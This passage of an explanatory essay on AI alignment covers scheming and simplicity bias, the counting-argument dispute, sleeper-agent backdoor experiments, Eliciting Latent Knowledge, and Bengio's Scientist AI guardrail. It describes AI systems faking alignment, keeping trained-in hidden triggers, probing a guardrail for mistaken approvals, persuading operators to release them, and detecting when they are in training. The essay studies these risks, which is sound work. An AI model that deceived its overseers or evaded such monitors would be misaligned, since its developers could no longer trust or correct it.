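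Carlsmith then asks how many parameters a simpler goal would save. A schemer must understand honesty and human values as well as an aligned system does in order to imitate one, so it saves nothing on storing those concepts. It could save parameters only in what he, following Hubinger, calls the pointer, the part of the network that marks which concept to pursue. A network with 2⁵⁰ concepts (about a quadrillion) can label each one with 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, a simpler pointer saves at most about 50 parameters out of a trillion.

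Whether such a small saving matters depends on why training favours simplicity. If simple goals help only because they free parameters for other uses, then 50 parameters are negligible. But if each extra bit halves a goal's probability, as it roughly did for functions in the small networks studied by Mingard and colleagues, then 50 bits would reduce it by a factor of about a quadrillion. Carlsmith notes that even enormous ratios can be easy to overcome. If each step of training eliminates half of the remaining goals, 100 steps would offset odds of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, and training a large model can take more than a million steps. Nobody has measured how strongly training favours simple goals in a large model, so neither calculation can establish whether the saving matters.

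A schemer also has to work out that performing well serves its goal, and keep checking whether it can safely stop pretending. Carlsmith guesses that this extra reasoning outweighs any benefit of having a simpler goal. He also points out that if training strongly favoured simple goals and nothing else mattered, a system trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximising the amount of hydrogen in the universe, just because hydrogen was easy to specify. He finds this hard to believe, and expects a system's goals to have some connection with its training.

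Hubinger adds that simplicity may not determine the outcome at all. In some experiments, training runs that differ only in their random choices produce networks that generalise very differently. A system's final goal could then depend on what it happened to learn first. He considers both possibilities plausible, but leans slightly towards the view that training usually converges on the same simple solution.

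### The dispute over counting goals

Carlsmith nevertheless puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human system that pursues goals, understands its own situation and has gone through standard training. His main reason is a counting argument rather than simplicity. In the general form given by *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, one should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. Carlsmith claims only that so many goals would lead to scheming that the possibility deserves substantial weight, and he doesn't assume that all goals are equally likely.

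Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. One of their examples is a network trained on 992 addition problems with numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems, and the number of functions that fit the training examples has about 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to the other problems, yet trained networks get many of them right. The architecture doesn't exclude functions that generalise badly, since researchers have deliberately trained networks that classify the training data almost perfectly and do no better than chance on new data.

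According to Belrose and Pope, the mistake is to treat all possibilities as equally likely when nothing is known about them. The probabilities this rule gives depend on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, any event gets a probability of 50% if the only two possibilities are "it happens" and "it doesn't".

Belrose and Pope also doubt that networks have goals in the sense the argument requires. In the argument, a goal is an entry in a slot, which training could fill with anything without changing the rest of the system. Belrose and Pope think that a network learns many habits suited to particular situations, and that a "goal" is a summary people give of the resulting behaviour. On this view, one predicts a system's goals by looking at the behaviour in its training data. They also argue that the known biases of neural networks count against scheming. Networks are biased towards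 smooth functions, but a schemer must behave completely differently in response to subtle signs that it can escape. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Belrose and Pope's example refutes any argument that gives all functions or all goals equal weight. But in the comments on their essay, critics replied that a proper count gives simpler goals more weight. Suppose 100 bits in a network determine its goal. If one goal requires particular values for only 20 of them, the other 80 can have any values, so 2⁸⁰ settings produce it. A goal that fixes 60 bits has only 2⁴⁰ settings, so the simpler goal is about a trillion times as common. Counting settings predicts that networks will generalise, since simple functions are common too, and it doesn't rule out simple unintended goals.

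Another weakness of the comparison with overfitting is that success on ordinary tests is good evidence against memorisation but weaker evidence against scheming. Researchers know from tests on new examples that networks generalise, because a network that had only memorised its training data would fail. A schemer would pass, because passing is part of its strategy. Belrose and Pope are right that the number of possible goals does not by itself make scheming likely. But their figure of 0.1% depends on how the biases measured in simpler networks affect a system that can plan, and there is little evidence about that.

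A 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues bears on one part of the dispute, whether training tends to remove deceptive reasoning because it is an unnecessary complication. They trained language models to misbehave in response to a particular cue, then gave them standard safety training. This removed the hidden behaviour from small models but not from large ones. The result is evidence against relying on safety training to remove deception, but it doesn't show much about whether deception would arise on its own, because the researchers trained it into the models.

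### Simple approximations to complicated values

Simplicity bias can give a system the wrong goal even if the system does not scheme. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues imagine developers who specify the intended behaviour in a constitution and thousands of pages of instructions, so completely that only one way of behaving fits the training data best. A shortcut that complies in most cases may still be much simpler than the intended behaviour. A Bayesian learner could, by the formula discussed earlier, choose the shortcut until it had enough data, and nobody knows how much is enough for something as complicated as human values.

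They cite a 2025 experiment as evidence that ordinary training can behave similarly. Carroll and colleagues trained transformers to solve simple regression problems from examples in the input. Training first moved towards a solution that worked on new problems, then settled on a more complex one that had memorised the training problems. The theory predicts this shift from simple to complex solutions as the amount of data grows. But the simple solution was the one that generalised, which is usually what developers want. The result supports the proposed mechanism but doesn't show that it favours bad goals.

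Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also note that developers often compress a finished model so it can run on a phone or robot. Compression makes the model simpler but somewhat less accurate, and it could remove the exceptions and fine distinctions that made the original behaviour acceptable.

### Truthful answers and convincing ones

The same problem affects systems that only answer questions. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, illustrates it with a diamond in a vault. An AI system predicts what the vault's camera will show. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the footage looks normal, but the system may have predicted the theft and represented it somewhere in its network. The owners want to train a second part of the system, the reporter, to answer "Is the diamond still there?"

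They train the reporter on cases that people can judge correctly from the footage. Two kinds of reporter would answer all of these cases correctly. One translates the system's prediction about the diamond into ordinary language. The other works out what a person watching the footage would say.

| Situation | Translator's answer | Answer a person would give |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond present, normal footage | Yes | Yes |
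| Diamond stolen, empty stand visible | No | No |
| Diamond stolen, picture in front of camera | No | Yes |

The third case is either missing from the training examples or has the wrong label because the people labeling it were fooled. Wrong labels are worse, since the reporter that imitates people then fits the training data better than the truthful one.

Simplicity may also favour the imitator. If the system represents the diamond much as people do, the truthful reporter can be very short because it only has to look up one fact. But a very capable system might describe the vault in terms that no person uses, and translating those terms could require a long reporter. The imitator needs a model of human judgement, which is also complicated, but a system that predicts people's behaviour may already contain one that the imitator can reuse. The truthful reporter therefore gets longer as the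 system's understanding moves further from ours, but the imitator does not necessarily get longer.

The problem matters for any plan to use AI as a source of scientific knowledge, including Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a "Scientist AI". A model could contain an excellent theory of some disease and still give researchers the answers they would have reached themselves. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many ways to train a truthful reporter, including penalties on complexity and computing time, and described a situation in which each could fail. For example, researchers could stage thefts that fool the people labelling the footage and then correct the labels themselves. A reporter trained on these cases might become truthful, or it might learn to imitate the researchers, whom a cleverer thief could also fool.

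## Scientist AI, a proposal to base safety on scientific reasoning

If developers can't reliably give an AI system the right goals, they could try to build one that has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. It would explain observations and estimate probabilities without trying to bring anything about. The lead author, Yoshua Bengio, is a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks.

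Bengio and his colleagues argue that an AI system can escape human control only if it has intelligence, goals and the ability to act. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and its only action would be to report probabilities.

### From theories to answers

The first part of the design, the world model, generates theories that explain the data. A theory's weight is proportional to its prior multiplied by the probability it gives to the data. As in the Solomonoff prior, each extra bit of description halves the prior. If one theory is 10 bits longer than another but makes the observed data 5,000 times as probable, it has about five times the weight. The paper does not settle which language the theories should be written in, although the choice affects their lengths.

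The second part, the inference machine, answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions according to their weights. Nobody can list every theory, so a neural network learns to approximate the average, and it can train on examples that the world model generates. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, whose rules fit on about a page of code. Playing well takes a large network, but the network can learn from games it plays against itself.

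Limited computing power changes which theories get the most weight. The equations of quantum physics are short, but a network can't work out what they imply for a large molecule, so it would underestimate how well they fit the data. The approximate rules of chemistry would therefore get more weight for that problem. In practice the system would favour theories that are short and take little computation to use, much as the time limits used by Grau-Moya and colleagues favoured short, fast programs.

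People lie and make mistakes, so an AI shouldn't treat everything they write as true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that labels each record as either a direct observation or something a person said. If a website claims that the earth is flat, the system treats the fact that the website made the claim as an observation, but still has to infer the earth's shape. It can then assign separate probabilities to "the diamond is in the vault" and "a person would say the diamond is in the vault". This addresses part of the problem of getting truthful answers from a network, though the paper acknowledges that a network could still contain knowledge that it can't express as statements.

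### Blocking a risky action

Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail for an AI agent, a system that acts on its own to achieve goals. Whenever the agent proposes an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold.

Suppose two theories fit the data. One has a weight of 0.9 and gives the action a 0.001 chance of causing harm. The other has a weight of 0.1 and gives it a 0.5 chance. The average is:

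0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0509

A more cautious rule uses the highest estimate from any plausible theory, which is 0.5.

| Rule | Estimated chance of harm | Threshold of 0.01 | Threshold of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best theory only | 0.001 | Allow | Allow |
| Average | 0.051 | Block | Allow |
| Cautious rule | 0.5 | Block | Block |

Averaging already prevents the system from ignoring the less likely theory. The cautious rule also protects against bad weights, since the theory with a weight of 0.1 may be the true one.

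*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which a cautious estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm. In the simplest case, the observations are independent draws from one source, the true theory is among those considered and has a prior above zero, and no two theories make identical predictions. With enough data, the true theory gets the highest weight and keeps it. From that point, the guardrail can multiply each theory's weight by its harm estimate and use the estimate from the theory with the largest product. A theory with less weight than the true one can have a larger product only if its harm estimate is higher, so the guardrail never underestimates the risk. In the example, the products are 0.0009 and 0.05, so it uses 0.5. However, the result doesn't specify how much data is enough.

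An agent's observations aren't independent draws, because its actions affect what it sees next. For this case the 2024 paper ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. The second theory in the example has a tenth of the combined weight, so the rule keeps it if α is 0.05 and drops it if α is 0.2. The guardrail then uses the highest harm estimate among the theories it kept. With probability at least 1 − d, this estimate is never below the true probability of harm, provided that:

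α < d × (prior of the true theory)

The guarantee holds because data generated by the true theory rarely count heavily against it. The probability that the theory's weight ever falls below d times its prior is at most d. If the prior is 0.01 and d is 0.05, there is at most a 5% chance that the weight ever drops below 0.0005.

A simplicity prior makes this condition very demanding. If the true theory takes 100 bits to write down, its prior probability is 2^(−100), and a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 4 × 10⁻³². The guardrail would then have to consider theories with almost no weight, some of which may predict harm from ordinary actions. Nobody knows the length of the true theory in advance, so a safe value of α can't be calculated.

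Bengio and colleagues tested the rules in a small simulated game in which an agent repeatedly chose one of ten actions. The actions' average rewards depended on an unknown list of ten zeros and ones, so there were 1,024 possible theories. A reward above a certain limit caused an explosion and ended the game. When α was close to 0, the cautious guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it blocked very little and explosions were common. Values in between performed about as well as averaging, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. The experiment gives little reason to prefer the cautious rule to the average in practice.

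Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its threshold was 0.1. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 rounds is 93%. Keeping that chance to 1% would require a threshold of about 0.0004 per action. A real agent might take thousands of actions a day, so a threshold that looks strict for one action may be far too loose overall.

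### What people still have to supply

The guardrail needs a definition of harm. The 2024 paper treats harm as a yes-or-no variable and leaves open how to produce data about it. An instruction such as "don't injure anyone" is ambiguous, so Scientist AI would consider several interpretations and could block an action that is harmful under any plausible one. This is a sensible use of uncertainty, but it still needs a way to judge which interpretations are plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that people's behaviour and a preference for simplicity are not enough to make that judgement.

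Records of past harm can also mislead. A variable in the records might mean that harm occurred, or only that someone recorded it. Both theories make the same predictions while the recording system works, so the data can't separate them. If the system fails, the data fit the second theory better, although it is wrong. Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping both theories in the cautious set and counting tampering with the records as harm, so that the guardrail could block the first attempt at tampering. This would help, but someone has to think of including tampering in the definition of harm.

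People also have to choose the threshold. A surgeon may reasonably accept an estimated 0.051 probability of serious harm in an operation that will probably save the patient's life, but nobody would accept the same estimated risk for a software update. Withholding an answer can do harm too, so the 2026 design compares the risk of giving an answer with the risk of withholding it.

Someone must then decide which harms to ask about, because a guardrail that estimates only the risk of injury could approve an action that wipes out a town's savings.

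Scientist AI addresses the part of alignment that concerns beliefs and honesty. If it worked, people could learn an action's probable effects from a system with no reason to deceive them. That would be a large contribution, because many of the feared ways of losing control of AI involve a system that hides its goals. People would still have to decide which outcomes are acceptable and whose interests count.

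### Whether a predictor could acquire goals

*Safety from Honesty* has to address an older worry about AI systems that only answer questions. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) points out that such a system can still affect the world through its answers, and that a skilled one might persuade its operators to release it. One design in that paper limits the system to a small set of answers believed to be safe. Probabilities can also affect the events they describe. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can make customers withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail. If developers rewarded a system for forecasts that came true, training could favour forecasts that cause the predicted event.

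Bengio and colleagues' 2026 solution is consequence invariance, which means that training uses a fixed dataset and never favours a model because of what its answers caused. Developers may not even choose between saved versions of the model by how accurate each proved after release. The model can predict the effects of its own answers, but training does not reward it for causing one effect rather than another.

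This removes an obvious incentive, but a dangerous model could still arise by accident. The paper therefore proves a bound:

probability of a dangerous model ≤ R × C

R is the largest share of dangerous models in any group when randomly initialised models are grouped by their training loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The theorem doesn't give a value for either R or C. The paper argues that R is small because serious harm would require the model to underestimate risk in a coordinated way, and that C is small because training never favours a model for the effects of its answers.

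This argument counts possibilities, as does the argument for scheming that Belrose and Pope criticised. It is more careful in one respect, since C allows for training results that differ from what the count predicts. Experiments on small networks by Mingard and colleagues offer some support, because the functions common under random weights closely predicted the results of training. It is unclear whether the same holds for a network that can model people and their plans.

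A trained network might also contain a process that pursues its own goal while answering most questions correctly. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process would either appear in the system's explanations or have to keep producing false estimates, which would raise the training loss. But their argument covers only harms that need many errors or very large ones, so it doesn't rule out a catastrophe that requires only one slightly wrong approval.

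The guarantees also depend on training the system from scratch. As a short-term measure, the 2025 paper proposes fine-tuning an existing language model to act as a guardrail. Such a model has learned to imitate people and has usually been rewarded for pleasing them, so it may have the problems that Scientist AI is supposed to avoid.

### Theories the system never finds

Approximate inference could fail in the cases where the guardrail matters most. In the earlier example, if the network never generated the theory that predicts a 0.5 chance of harm, the average and the cautious rule would both give 0.001, and comparing the theories it did find would not reveal the mistake.

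Bengio and colleagues accept that no practical search can guarantee finding every good theory. They suggest giving the system all the theories scientists have proposed, and using stricter thresholds where its estimates are uncertain. They also expect its answers to improve with more computing power. These measures are reasonable for familiar dangers but help less with a new technology, for which scientists may not have proposed the right theory yet.

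An agent could also look for the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly approves one in 1,000 dangerous actions, an agent that tries 10,000 will get about ten approved. The 2024 paper lists this as an open problem. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio thinks the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent.

### Simple theories that mislead

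A prior that favours short theories could give a lot of weight to a misleading one. Suppose one theory describes the physical world, and another describes an intelligent being that works out the first theory's predictions and repeats them until a crucial question comes up, then answers it falsely. Until then both theories fit the data equally well, so the misleading theory gets more weight if it is shorter.

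Nobody knows whether the misleading theory or the honest theory would be shorter. The misleading theory seems to need all of physics plus a deceiver, but a short program can produce very complicated things, so a program that generates a universe containing such a being might also be short. The honest theory has to specify both the laws of physics and where in the physical world the data come from. The objection is speculative, but it applies even to a system that does its Bayesian calculations perfectly.

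The 2025 paper's account of limited computing power suggests a reply. Working out what a being would calculate about physics takes more computation than applying the physics directly, so an approximate system should give the misleading theory less weight. This is probably the best reply available, but this lower weight results from the limits on computation, so the effect may weaken as computing power grows. That would count against the proposal's prediction that more computing power will make the system safer.

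In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues reply differently, arguing that only a small share of possible theories could support a complicated harmful plan, and that even a hidden strategic agent would have to produce a rare pattern of false estimates. But under a simplicity prior, one short theory can outweigh billions of long ones, so a small share of the theories can still carry much of the weight. Their bound also concerns models that depart from the ideal Bayesian answer. If that answer is misleading, a perfectly trained model will repeat it. They assume that the ideal answer accounts for the relevant dangers well enough, and say that their theorems don't settle whether it does.

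The cautious rule offers some protection against a misleading theory. Suppose the misleading theory has a weight of 0.999 and predicts no harm from a dangerous action, while the true theory has a weight of 0.001 and predicts a 0.5 chance of harm. The weighted average is only 0.0005, but the cautious rule gives 0.5 as long as α is low enough to keep the true theory. However, the rule would also let a misleading theory block harmless actions by predicting harm from them. The 2024 paper acknowledges that some simple theories might do this no matter how much data the system has.

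### Misuse and competition from agents

A user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some goal, carrying it out and reporting the result. The user would be supplying the goals and the ability to act that the designers left out. A second copy of Scientist AI could refuse dangerous requests, but someone who controls the whole system could remove it. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures aren't enough and call for laws and international treaties as well.

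Companies may also prefer agents because agents can do more paid work. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that Bengio acknowledges this, and that most leading laboratories still favour agents under pressure to make immediate profits. The guardrail partly addresses this, since a company could keep its agent and add a check. But if the check takes as much computation as the agent, it doubles the computing bill, and every false alarm blocks useful work. Bengio and colleagues hope that countries will find it easier to agree on limits for agents if a safer system provides many of the same benefits, though the design can't guarantee this.

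### LawZero's work so far

Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. TRT World reported its funding as $30 million, while Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported $40 million. In mid-2026 LawZero had about 25 researchers and aimed to have about 70 by the end of the year.

Its main theoretical publication is the safety case, which LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced on 2 July. The safety case describes what the software that labels facts and claims must do, but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. LawZero has also published a non-technical overview, which describes a generator that proposes ideas and a neutral estimator that checks them.

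LawZero's researchers experimented on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, by masking part of the activity or adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Some training methods use the same kind of masking, so the researchers suggest that a model might be able to detect that it is in training. This finding matters for safety tests that rely on a model not knowing when it is in training, but the experiments don't test whether Scientist AI would work.

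Evidence for the design is still limited. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues noted that researchers had tried the proposed methods for weighting theories only in narrow fields, on theories short enough for fairly small networks to generate. In July 2026 LawZero announced that it would use computing resources donated by the chipmaker NVIDIA to train and evaluate the main parts of Scientist AI at a larger scale. According to TRT World, Bengio plans to demonstrate the method on open-source models first, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a version as large as the leading systems.
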